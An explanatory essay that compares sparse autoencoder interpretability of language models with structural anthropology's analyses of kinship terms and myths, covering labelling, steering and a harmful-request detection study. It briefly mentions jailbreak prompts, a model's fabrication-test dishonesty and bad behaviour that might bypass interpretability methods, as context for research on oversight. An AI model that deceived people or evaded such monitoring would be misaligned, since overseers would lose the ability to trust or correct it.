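Researchers usually name a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they share. People did this at first, but language models now do most of it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the 40 passages that most strongly activated the latent, and a model then tested the label on other passages. Labelling 540 latents cost about $5, and scoring the labels another $45. At that price, labelling and scoring the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $3 million.

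Researchers have several ways of scoring a label. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

| Score | What the scoring model does with the label |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the latent will be at each word |
| Detection | Decides which passages activate the latent |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the latent |
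| Purity | Rates how well passages fit the label, to see whether the best fits activate the latent most |

These scores improve on the Oedipus columns because a label can fail the test. But some researchers still don't test their labels on new texts. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a latent's strongest examples and returns a description and a score for how interpretable the latent is. The researchers compared its judgements with people's, which guards against careless grading but doesn't show whether the description would predict anything about new texts. *Case Study*, a web page that assesses the evidence for sparse autoencoder features, calls such confirmation circular because the label came from the same examples.

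### Why the strongest examples flatter a label

A latent that is active at one place in a thousand will be active 10,000 times in 10 million words. The 40 strongest examples are 0.4% of these and not a fair sample. A latent has a high value when the model's activation lies far along the latent's direction, so the strongest examples tend to be the purest, while weaker values often come from interference. Someone who saw only the strongest examples for Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent, for instance, would have expected far fewer exceptions than it had.

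The label "Arabic script" is good enough if the weak values are mostly noise that has no effect on later layers. If the model uses them, the label leaves out part of what the latent does.

A list of strong examples also doesn't show where a latent stops responding, so labels tend to be too broad. Suppose a latent responds only to rugby, but its label is "sport". A detection test might use 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones, of which perhaps two are about sport. Predictions based on the label would be right for 98 of the 100 passages. But if only one sports passage in 20 is about rugby, they would be wrong for 95% of all sports passages.

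*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two cases. Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their labels, described one latent as responding to instructions for web development, but passages written to fit that description didn't activate it. A baseline method labelled another latent "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. New passages written to fit this narrower description activated it more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the broad label fit the examples even though it was wrong about the latent. Both cases are used to demonstrate the strengths of a new labelling method, so they may not be typical.

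Some researchers choose their examples more carefully. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the labelling model ten documents that activate the latent and ten that don't. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) takes examples from each tenth of the latent's range of activity, both to write the label and to test it. Others claim less for their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, calls its labels "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names.

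### How stable the scores are

Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps its score when researchers change something that shouldn't matter. They used autoencoders for Pythia 160M and for Apertus 8B, a larger open model. The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 would mean every latent kept its score, and the team counts 0.75 or more as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

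| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |

Scores depended heavily on the choice of examples and little on the choice of words. On both simulation and detection, the ten best latents in one draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who presents the highest-scoring latents as the clearest may therefore be presenting ones that scored well because of a lucky draw.

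A latent's score can reasonably change between collections, since a latent for computer code should do badly on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between two collections of general web text. Small samples probably explain some of this instability. Each collection contained 10,000 passages of 32 tokens (the short pieces a model divides text into), so a latent active at one token in 10,000 would have had only about 32 examples.

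Averages over many latents hide the problem. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four collections, where guessing would give 0.5. At that level, a scoring model given one passage that strongly activates a latent and one random passage ranks the first higher only about two times in three. Other projects report much higher scores, but they use different models and procedures. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%, so small differences between papers mean little.

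### Testing a group without naming it

A poor score can mean either that the latent groups passages badly or that it groups them well but has a bad label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated these two cases by leaving out the label. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They call the fraction of new passages that activated the latent its sensitivity.

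The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents. Among 1,347 latents whose labels scored 0.9 or higher, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) to a fifth or fewer. Most latents with good labels therefore did well, but the exceptions matter if someone uses a latent to detect harmful requests, because it could miss most of them even if its label scored nearly perfectly. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, as expected if absorption is one of the causes.

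These figures may be too favourable. Tian and colleagues began with 10,000 latents but kept only 2,061, because the rest were too rare or didn't respond reliably even to shortened versions of their own examples. They acknowledge that this filtering may have biased the sample towards simpler latents.

Two of their observations show how labels can mislead. In early experiments, adding an automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. They suspect the labels were too general and lost information that the examples contained. They also looked at latents with high sensitivity but badly scoring labels, and found that most seemed to be good, interpretable groups that the automatic evaluation had failed to recognize.

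### Units that people have no word for

Tian and colleagues also checked whether the passages that failed to activate a latent resembled its examples. People who didn't know which passages had activated the latent rated 79% of those that failed "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of those that succeeded. Tian and colleagues conclude that the latents, not the passages, caused the failures.

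That is probably right in many cases, but the result has another possible explanation. English speakers hear the *p* sounds in "pin" and "spin" as the same, while in Thai the difference between them can change one word into another. English speakers judging recordings of Thai would call some pairs of words indistinguishable, and might think a Thai listener who told them apart was being inconsistent. Similarly, when a latent responds to only some of a set of similar passages, its response may depend on a distinction that people don't notice. The latent for "Hates" would look unreliable to anyone who thought it was for verbs. Linguists can ask Thai speakers whether a distinction matters, but AI researchers have to test whether it changes what the model does.

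Automatic labelling makes such units easy to overlook. The labelling model learned its categories from human writing and is instructed to write descriptions that people can understand. Two labelling models may agree because the label is right, or because both learned from similar texts. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains a model to put latents into words, also filters its latents with the help of a judging model. The judge is instructed to be cautious about vague explanations such as "things" or "context words". This is sensible, but it could also remove a precise latent that has no short description in English.

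*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes two ways to assess latents without writing labels. They can identify a good group that nobody has named, if the judge can see what its members have in common. They would still miss something like Lewis Smith's counter, which corresponds to nothing in the text. Researchers could give such a latent a number, as linguists could with a phoneme, and record what the model does when it is active. But someone searching a list of labels for signs of deception would not find a latent that had only a number.

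## Whether the mind or the model uses the units

Two people can multiply 18 by 5 and both get 90, one by adding 50 and 40 and the other by halving 18 and multiplying by ten. Someone who saw only the answers could write a rule that predicted them all without knowing how either person calculates. Anthropologists met the same problem with words for relatives. A decomposition of these words can predict which one people will use without matching how they think. Anthropologists call a decomposition psychologically real if it also matches how people think.

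In *Componential Analysis*, Goodenough explains that people on Moala, an island in Fiji, use one set of kinship terms for some relatives of their own generation or the next, and another for the rest. The choice depends on the chain of relatives connecting two people. An analyst can count certain pairs in the chain who differ in sex, add certain marriages, and check whether the total is even or odd. Moalans don't need to count, because they can work from a relative the two people share. If Ana is odd to Ben and Ben is odd to Carl, then Ana is even to Carl. Both methods always give the same term, so a record of the terms people use can't show which method they follow, or whether they follow either.

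### Fifteen English words

Anthony Wallace and John Atkins posed the problem in 1960, in an article on the meaning of kinship terms. They distinguished 15 English words for blood relatives, from "grandfather" to "cousin", by sex, generation and lineality. Generation ran from two above the speaker to two below. Lineality divided relatives into ancestors and descendants, closer side branches such as brothers and uncles, and cousins.

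Wallace and Atkins called an analysis structurally real if it accurately predicted how people use the words. To be psychologically real, it also had to use the criteria that speakers themselves use. They thought anthropologists could achieve structural reality but only approximate psychological reality, and they did not claim that their own analysis was the best. They suggested asking people to define words, sort them and answer hypothetical questions, but they didn't carry out these tests.

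Goodenough's encyclopedia entry describes checking an analysis by changing one property at a time. An uncle is, among other things, a male relative in a senior generation. Changing the sex turns "uncle" into "aunt", and changing the generation to a junior one gives "nephew". The check resembles the linguists' substitution test and shows that sex and generation affect which word is correct. But any other analysis that assigned the same words to the same relatives would also pass, so the check establishes only structural reality.

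In 1965 Goodenough analysed a larger set of English terms, acting as his own informant. According to Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, Goodenough rejected analyses that "just didn't sit right". He found that he could think about some of the terms using either of two models. His report was candid, but people are often poor judges of how they do things. For example, most English speakers can't state the rule that makes "the big red bus" sound better than "the red big bus".

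### Grandfather, father and grandson

In 1964 A. Kimball Romney and Roy D'Andrade compared rival analyses by experiment. They proposed an alternative to Wallace and Atkins's analysis, with only two degrees of lineality. They also grouped reciprocal words such as "grandfather" and "grandson", which describe the same relationship from opposite ends. The two analyses placed these words differently:

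| | Wallace and Atkins | Romney and D'Andrade |
|---|---|---|
| **Grandfather** | two generations above | two generations away, senior |
| **Father** | one generation above | one generation away, senior |
| **Grandson** | two generations below | two generations away, junior |

Romney and D'Andrade gave 116 high school students all 56 possible sets of three from eight terms for male relatives and asked which term in each set differed most from the other two. One set was "grandfather", "father" and "grandson". On Wallace and Atkins's scale, a grandfather and a father are one generation apart and a grandson is at least three from either, so students should pick "grandson". If reciprocal terms such as "grandfather" and "grandson" belong together, students should pick "father".

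The students judged reciprocal words to be more alike than words closer in generation. Romney and D'Andrade also used the answers to map the words, placing similar ones close together. The map's three dimensions matched reciprocity, generational distance and lineality, the properties in their own analysis. They concluded that their analysis had greater psychological validity.

The result is weaker support than it seems. Their analysis also classes grandfathers and fathers together as senior, so it predicts "father" only if the number of generations matters more than the direction. More seriously, the result depends on the wording. Boster reports that when the choices are "my grandfather", "my father" and "my grandson", most people pick "my grandson", as Wallace and Atkins's analysis predicts. He thinks "my" makes people picture two older men and a youth instead of comparing relationships.

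One explanation is that English speakers can sort relatives in both ways and that the question prompts one or the other. If so, neither analysis is the only psychologically real one. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto suspected in 1966 that Americans had several kinship systems, perhaps varying with age and sex. The experiment could not rule this out because it tested only high school students and used only words for male relatives.

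Another difficulty is that people may judge similarity by properties they don't use when choosing a word. Burling, who had counted the possible analyses, thought that no test of behaviour could reveal what was in people's heads. Wallace disagreed and wanted tests independent of the analysis. Wierzbicka (1987) was more hopeful still, arguing in *Kinship semantics* that anthropologists could find psychologically real meanings if they defined kinship terms using concepts that every language has words for.

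Comparing languages also provides some evidence about what people find natural. Boster describes a 1967 study in which Sara Nerlove and Romney considered eight kinds of sibling, distinguished by the speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and which of the two was older. There are 4,140 ways to group them under one or more words, but only 12 occurred regularly in a sample of 245 societies. Nerlove and Romney attributed this partly to limits on thought that all people share. Their explanation is plausible and makes some analyses more likely, but we can't tell from it which one a particular speaker uses.

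Romney and D'Andrade had at least tested an analysis on data that they hadn't used to build it. According to Boster, few others did the same. Anthropologists began to build their models directly from people's similarity judgements, so they no longer had separate judgements to test the models on.

### Whose thought it is

Lévi-Strauss made claims about thought on a much larger scale. The first volume of *Mythologiques*, *The Raw and the Cooked* in English, drew on 187 South American myths, according to the New York Review of Books. He claimed that people in the region feel a logical similarity between contrasts in cooking, in sound and in human self-consciousness. This claim about what people think could be false even if every myth fitted it.

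In the introduction to the book, Lévi-Strauss seemed to dismiss the question. He wrote that, for understanding human thought, "it comes to the same thing in the end" whether the thought of South American Indians takes shape through his or his through theirs. The anthropologist David Maybury-Lewis, who had studied Brazilian societies himself, thought this begged the question. In *Claude Levi-Strauss and the Search for Structure* (1988), he objected that if Lévi-Strauss had misinterpreted the Indians, their thought was in a sense not in his analysis at all.

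There is a reasonable defence of Lévi-Strauss's remark, but it supports only very general conclusions, such as that people think in contrasts. If all human minds work alike, then his own mind is evidence about the others, just as one healthy heart is evidence about other hearts. That couldn't show that a particular society connects cooking with noise. Goodenough could use himself as an informant on English kinship because he was a native speaker, but Lévi-Strauss had no such connection to the myths he was analysing.

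Maybury-Lewis raised a similar doubt about the Oedipus table. Christian fundamentalists believe that God made Adam from the earth, and they also know where babies come from, but the difference doesn't trouble them. He saw no reason to think it troubled the Greeks enough to invent myths about it. Anthropologists could no longer question the ancient Greeks, and even with living storytellers they could only ask questions and watch. They couldn't remove a storyteller's idea of birth from the earth and see how that person then told the story.

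### Changing one latent

Researchers can do something very like this to a language model by running it on a text, changing the value of one latent, and letting the model continue from the altered activation. Setting the latent to zero is called ablation, and setting it to a higher value is a form of steering.

An autoencoder's copy of an activation is never perfect, so replacing the activation with the copy would cause changes of its own. Researchers avoid this by working out the error in the copy and adding it back after the edit. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the steps, which together amount to

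x′ = x + (α − z)d

Here x is the original activation, z is the latent's value, d is its direction, and α is the value the researchers choose. If the latent's value is 2 and they set it to 10, the activation moves 8 units along d. If they set it to 0, the activation moves 2 units the other way. Nothing else changes, and the equation doesn't use the rest of the dictionary.

Ablation can show that a model normally uses something along a direction, while steering shows what the direction can make the model do. When Bricken and colleagues removed their Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic, so something along that direction normally helps with Arabic. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

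### Tracing a chain of steps

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers extended these experiments from single latents to chains of latents. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces parts of the model with transcoders and maps how strongly each latent contributes to later ones. The map describes this replacement model, which might not work like the original, so the researchers check the map by editing the original.

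In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map suggested that the model first represented Texas and then used this to reach "Austin". Replacing the activity for Texas with activity for California made the model answer "Sacramento". This is better evidence than making a model talk about a bridge, because the edit changed a step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and the output changed as the proposed chain predicted. Wallace and Atkins would have needed a similar experiment, showing that changing someone's idea of a relative's generation changed the word they used for that relative.

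In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The announcement, relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, describes a small set of representations that Claude can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. One experiment trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state its principles in reflections added to conversations, without training the behaviour itself. According to the research round-up *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the model's dishonesty on a fabrication test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the vectors that the training had implanted raised it back to 0.22.

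The ablation therefore reversed about five-sixths of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the implanted vectors caused most of it. External researchers also reproduced the paper's core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But the experiment tested vectors that a known training procedure had just implanted, which is easier than finding the units of a finished model. The paper also concedes that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the workspace entirely, so a model might cause harm without using any representations the method can read.

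### Steering against simpler methods

If a dictionary contains the units that a model uses, we might expect its latents to steer the model well. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 by comparing sparse autoencoders with other ways of making a model write about a chosen concept. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the labels of Gemma Scope latents.

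One rival method, difference-in-means, finds a direction for a concept by taking the average activations for texts that contain the concept and subtracting the average for texts that don't. The team used only 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without. They also tried prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, and finetuning, which changes the model's weights.

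Another language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the original instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was their harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a method gained nothing by making the model repeat "bridge" over and over.

Prompting worked best, followed by finetuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and difference-in-means beat them at both steering and detecting concepts. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns a direction from labelled examples, and it came close to prompting and finetuning.

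These results count against sparse autoencoders as a practical tool for steering. They are weaker evidence about whether latents are natural units, because a latent can have a real effect and a wrong label. If a latent for rugby is labeled "sport", steering with it will do badly at making a model write about tennis. Prompting is also an odd standard for judging a direction inside a model, since companies train models to follow instructions.

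Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag to latents that were often active in posts with the tag and rarely active in others. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents, trying 20 strengths for each instead of using one for all.

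With these changes, the latents came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, although prompting still did better. The improvement suggests that poor labels and poorly chosen strengths explain part of the *AxBench* result. But before making the final selection, the researchers had also kept only the small group of latents with the best scores for predicted steering, so their main result doesn't show how well a typical latent steers. They report that latents chosen only for interpretability also had surprisingly strong effects matching their labels, which is more relevant to whether labels are right.

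Jørgensen and Hansen go further and write that successful steering would confirm what might be considered the "ground truth" labels of latents. Results with difference-in-means give good reason to doubt this. The method can produce a direction for any concept that researchers can write examples of, and it steered better than the latents did in *AxBench*. If successful steering identified a model's natural units, every such concept could count as one.

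### Different directions with the same effect

Suppose a simple model has two numbers in its activation. The first controls how much it writes about baseball, and the second controls how formal its writing is, so the model's direction for baseball is (1, 0). One dictionary has a latent with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and another has one with the direction (0.8, −0.6). Researchers push the activation along each direction until both make the model write about baseball equally often.

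| Direction | Size of push | Change in baseball | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 12.5 | +10 | +7.5 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 12.5 | +10 | −7.5 |

All three directions look equally good when researchers measure only baseball. But the two latents have a similarity of 0.28, far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required to count two latents as the same. Steering tests also hide the fact that the latents need a greater strength, because researchers choose the best strength for each direction.

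Something like this seems to happen in real models. The near-random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested worked about as well as ordinary ones for editing facts. Those edits changed what the model wrote, so the directions had a causal effect, but they can't all have been the model's own units.

A steering experiment can show that moving a model's activations along a direction changes its output. To conclude that the direction is a natural unit the model uses, researchers also need to show that the effect comes from that direction rather than from others that overlap with it, and that the model's activations vary along it in ordinary use.

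Merged features make the first requirement harder to meet. If one dictionary has perpendicular latents for blue and square and another has a merged latent for blue squares, pushing the activation by one unit along each separate direction produces the same activation as pushing it by √2 along the merged one. The model must then respond identically, so measuring its response can't distinguish the two pushes.

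To tell these dictionaries apart, researchers have to try other edits, such as pushing along the blue direction alone. If the model then writes about blue circles and blue triangles as readily as blue squares, the dictionary with separate latents gives a simpler account. This doesn't rule out the merged dictionary, because a combination of its latents might describe the same push. Experiments can show how a model responds to each edit, but if both dictionaries describe all the responses, choosing between them still requires a preference for the simpler one. Analysts of kinship terms relied on the same preference, though they had far less evidence.

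### Stronger tests

Measuring side effects would have exposed both latents in the baseball example. *Case Study* recommends a stricter test from neuroscience, called double dissociation. Removing one latent should damage one ability and spare a second, while removing another latent should do the reverse. Researchers might check whether removing the Golden Gate Bridge latent harms answers about that bridge but not about the Brooklyn Bridge, and whether removing a Brooklyn Bridge latent does the opposite. A general bridge latent would fail this test even if it steered the model well. According to *Case Study*, researchers have hardly ever run such tests on sparse autoencoder features.

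The size of the intervention also matters. *Case Study* reports that the clearest demonstrations of steering set a latent to about five to ten times its typical value, and that the text becomes incoherent at the top of this range and beyond. Such extreme values can reveal a response that the model never uses, just as pressing on a closed eye can produce spots of light even though people don't normally see by pressure. A better experiment sets the latent to a value it has in other ordinary text. If a latent represents the language of a document, for example, researchers could replace its value in a French text with its value in a German one and see whether the model continues in German.

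Ablation has an advantage here. Most latents are at zero most of the time, so removing one usually leaves a fairly normal activation. But if removing a latent has no effect, the model may not use it, or other parts of the model may be compensating for its loss. Removing several related latents together can help distinguish these cases.

Circuit tracing also lets researchers test the steps between input and output. If a latent for Texas is a real step on the way to "Austin", changing it should alter later latents in the predicted order, as well as the answer. Researchers can also try the method on a mechanism they already understand, as Goodfire set out to do in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. They can then compare the traced steps with the known mechanism, which they can't do when tracing an unfamiliar one.

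These experiments could also test whether a latent that recurs across training runs is more likely to be one the model uses. Researchers could take latents of similar frequency and strength, some found in every run and some in only one, and ablate each at its ordinary values. If recurrence is a sign of use, removing the shared latents should damage the corresponding ability more, and other abilities less, than removing the rest. If removing either group had similar effects, agreement between runs would be a poor guide to what the model uses.

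## What could show a decomposition to be wrong

An ablation experiment can count against the idea it was meant to support. Critics of structuralism complained that no myth could count against Lévi-Strauss in this way. In *The Raw and the Cooked*, he explained a jaguar's closed jaws in one myth by the wide-open jaws in another. Kurzweil (1975) gives this example and objects that structuralism's method "can't be validated" and is at times part of the theory. If the jaws had been open in both myths, Lévi-Strauss could have counted that as a match.

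### When every version fits

The charge is that Lévi-Strauss's method gives the same verdict on any version of a myth:

1. A version with the expected contrast confirms the structure.
2. A version with the contrast reversed is an inversion of the structure, so it confirms it too.
3. A version with something in between is a mediation of the contrast, which is also part of the structure.

Suppose an analyst describes a myth using four two-way contrasts, such as whether the hero is young or old and whether he goes up or down. These contrasts give 16 possible versions of the myth, and how many fit the analysis depends on which changes the analyst allows.

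| Versions the analyst accepts | Number that fit, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Only the original contrasts | 1 |
| The original, or all four contrasts reversed | 2 |
| The original with any of the contrasts reversed | 16 |

Under the last rule, a new version that fits is no evidence, because every version would have fitted. Someone who thought the structure had a 50% chance of being real should still think so afterwards. Under the middle rule, a new version is certain to fit if the structure is real, but has a one in eight chance of fitting if storytellers combine the contrasts at random. A version that fits should then raise the 50% to about 89%.

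Inversions are acceptable if the analyst limits them beforehand. The three Zuni war stories are fairly good evidence because the side with sinew bowstrings could have won one of the wars. But Lévi-Strauss's method would have allowed him to call that an inversion.

### Lévi-Strauss's answer

Guille-Escuret's *Refutable Anthropology and Falsified Science* quotes the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that experience be able to refute any scientific system. Popper formed this view partly out of dissatisfaction with Marxists and Freudians, whose theories seemed to him closed to criticism.

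Lévi-Strauss replied in a short preface to the English edition of the second volume of *Structural Anthropology* (1976). According to a summary on a literary criticism blog, *levi strauss claude* (2007), he doubted that Popper's criterion applied to anthropology, which he did not yet consider an established science. He argued that when people study themselves, their preferences affect the result, so which hypotheses survive depends on philosophical choices. He thought a hypothesis about human beings could have only relative value, by accounting for more facts than the ideas it replaces.

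Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals favours the wrong theories when it is the only test, although it is a sensible standard that scientists in every field use. An analyst who allows any contrast to be reversed accounts for all 16 versions of the myth, while a more careful rival who allows only complete reversal accounts for two. By Lévi-Strauss's standard the first analyst wins, even though the first analysis doesn't predict which versions storytellers will tell.

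Guille-Escuret, an anthropologist, defends his field differently. He argues that Popper combined two requirements, that evidence could refute a theory and that this evidence must come from experiments. The second, he says, excludes anthropology by decree. He reasons that an experiment is only one kind of comparison, so other comparisons should be able to refute theories too. He is right about comparison, but Popper's word was "experience", which includes observation. The French *expérience* can mean either experience or experiment, which may partly explain the misunderstanding. Guille-Escuret's argument makes it harder to excuse Lévi-Strauss, because if comparing myths can refute a theory, anthropologists can reasonably ask which comparison would refute his.

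Some structuralists were willing to have their claims tested and did not want a separate standard for their field. In *Structuralism in cultural anthropology*, Maranda (1972) promised readers "a few testable hypotheses and their verification".

### A way of looking at things

Leach discussed the preface in his 1977 review of the book. He acknowledged that the technique often fails in unsympathetic hands, but defended structuralism as "a special way of looking at things". He thought falsifiability was beside the point and considered it "scarcely relevant" whether Lévi-Strauss was right, because the arguments had influenced serious thinkers all over the world for 25 years.

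This defence gives up a lot, because Lévi-Strauss claimed to have found something real in myths and in the mind, and a way of looking at things can be fruitful without being true. Influence isn't evidence for his claim, since mistaken theories have also influenced serious thinkers.

Leach was less generous about how Lévi-Strauss treated criticism, noting that his revisions to the essays were all defensive and that he hardly ever considered that he might have made a mistake. Leach thought that Lévi-Strauss saw structuralism as a geometry of the mind which, like Euclid's, was true for all time within its own limits. The comparison is good but doesn't help Lévi-Strauss much. Although no measurement could refute Euclid's theorems, physicists can measure whether space obeys them, and near a massive object it doesn't. Similarly, showing that a system of oppositions is consistent doesn't show that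 storytellers think that way.

### Excuses for a dictionary

Some claims about sparse autoencoders are easier to refute than others. A claim about one latent is easy to refute by finding texts where the latent behaves unexpectedly. A claim that a dictionary is complete fails if a larger dictionary adds information. But the failure of any particular dictionary doesn't refute the claim that a model is made of features that some dictionary would find. Researchers can measure at least four kinds of failure, but each is easy to explain away.

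| What researchers measure | A bad result | A possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The copies differ from the activations | The dictionary is too small |
| Activity left unexplained | The model needs what the copies omit | The missing features are rare |
| Prediction on new text | A latent doesn't respond where its label says it should | The label is wrong, not the latent |
| Usefulness | A simpler method does better | The task doesn't suit autoencoders |

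Any of these excuses may be true, and most of them can be tested, unlike an appeal to an inversion in a myth. Researchers can train a larger dictionary or write a better label and see whether the problem goes away.

Wes Gurnee devised a test of the activity that an autoencoder leaves unexplained. The test replaces a model's activations with the autoencoder's copies and measures how much the model's predictions change, then repeats this with activations that have a random error of the same size. Gurnee found that the copies changed the predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, found a ratio of about 3 in a different model, OpenLLaMA 3B. The copies therefore leave out something the model uses, and a good reconstruction score can hide this loss.

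### Detecting harmful requests

The best-known failure came when Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers tried to use sparse autoencoders, which they had hoped would succeed. In an earlier progress update, they had given their two main goals as scaling autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible.

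The task was to detect whether a user's request to Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but only asked for something like a word count. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

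A linear probe, a simple classifier that finds one direction from labelled examples, did better on the unfamiliar examples than classifiers that used autoencoder latents. It scored 0.999, which is the chance of ranking a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. The researchers had expected the autoencoders to have the advantage, because a classifier that used only a few latents should pick out the important concepts, while one that used the whole activation might learn accidental patterns in the training data.

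Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's copies instead of the original activations lowered its score by less than 0.002 on familiar examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the copies had lost information that mattered for the task.

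The prediction clearly failed, but it is harder to say which assumption behind it was wrong. Smith and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would work poorly. The dictionary may have missed some concepts or learned them badly. Or it may represent accidental patterns as clearly as important ones, so that using few latents gives no protection against them. They also came to doubt their original reasoning that a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe. These are honest doubts, but a prediction is a poor test of a theory if researchers can decide afterwards that the theory didn't imply it.

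The DeepMind team said this result alone would not have made them change direction. But other groups had also found that autoencoders did worse than simpler methods, including at steering in *AxBench*, and there were few convincing successes. The team therefore gave lower priority to basic research on autoencoders and turned to comparing models with one another and studying models trained to deceive. They did not call autoencoders useless, and they admitted that it was extremely hard to tell fundamental problems from fixable ones.

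In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew the much broader conclusion that language models, like the weather, are too complex to explain from their smallest parts, and that researchers should study patterns across many neurons instead. They also wrote that DeepMind was deprioritizing mechanistic interpretability, although the team had only moved to other projects within the field. The DeepMind result only partly supports their view. It counts against one way of finding directions, but the linear probe's success shows that a single direction can carry a lot of information about a complicated concept.

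### A hundred and thirteen datasets

A result on one task might only reflect a bad choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, each a yes-or-no question about a piece of text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared classifiers built on latents with five standard methods, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

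They imitated a researcher who can try several methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and scored it on another, both with and without autoencoders among the options. With plenty of data, the procedure picked an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average score was slightly lower than when autoencoders were excluded. This suggests that the autoencoders it picked had looked better during selection only by luck.

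The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured a good set of concepts. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelled up to half the examples, and tested classifiers on text unlike their training data. Autoencoders gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

A latent can be a real unit even if its label is wrong. One latent, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. This refutes the claim that the latent represents living rooms, but the latent could still be a genuine feature for the English phrase.

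Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into an earlier Anthropic report that autoencoders slightly beat ordinary classifiers. In their own basic comparison, autoencoders won only 2.2% of the time. When they followed Anthropic in letting the autoencoder use a whole passage instead of its last token, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary classifiers a better way to use the whole passage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the project, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and that promising results repeatedly disappeared like this.

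Their study is strong evidence that these autoencoders were not useful for classification, but weaker evidence about natural units, as they acknowledge, because even a model's true features might improve a classifier only a little. A list of other directions may not help someone who already has enough labelled examples to find the right one.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

In both studies, the researchers had decided beforehand which concept to look for. *Position* (2025), which argues for using autoencoders "to discover unknowns", replies that the researchers chose the wrong kind of task. People can label examples of a known concept and train a classifier on them, but they can't label examples of a concept they haven't identified. Autoencoders might help a hospital discover what predicts an illness, or an auditor discover what biases a model's answers.

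The DeepMind team compared harmful and harmless prompts and noticed that one of the most useful latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this difference, which probably helped the linear probe that later beat the autoencoders. Nobody had thought to look for question marks, and the researchers were not sure they would have noticed the problem without the latent.

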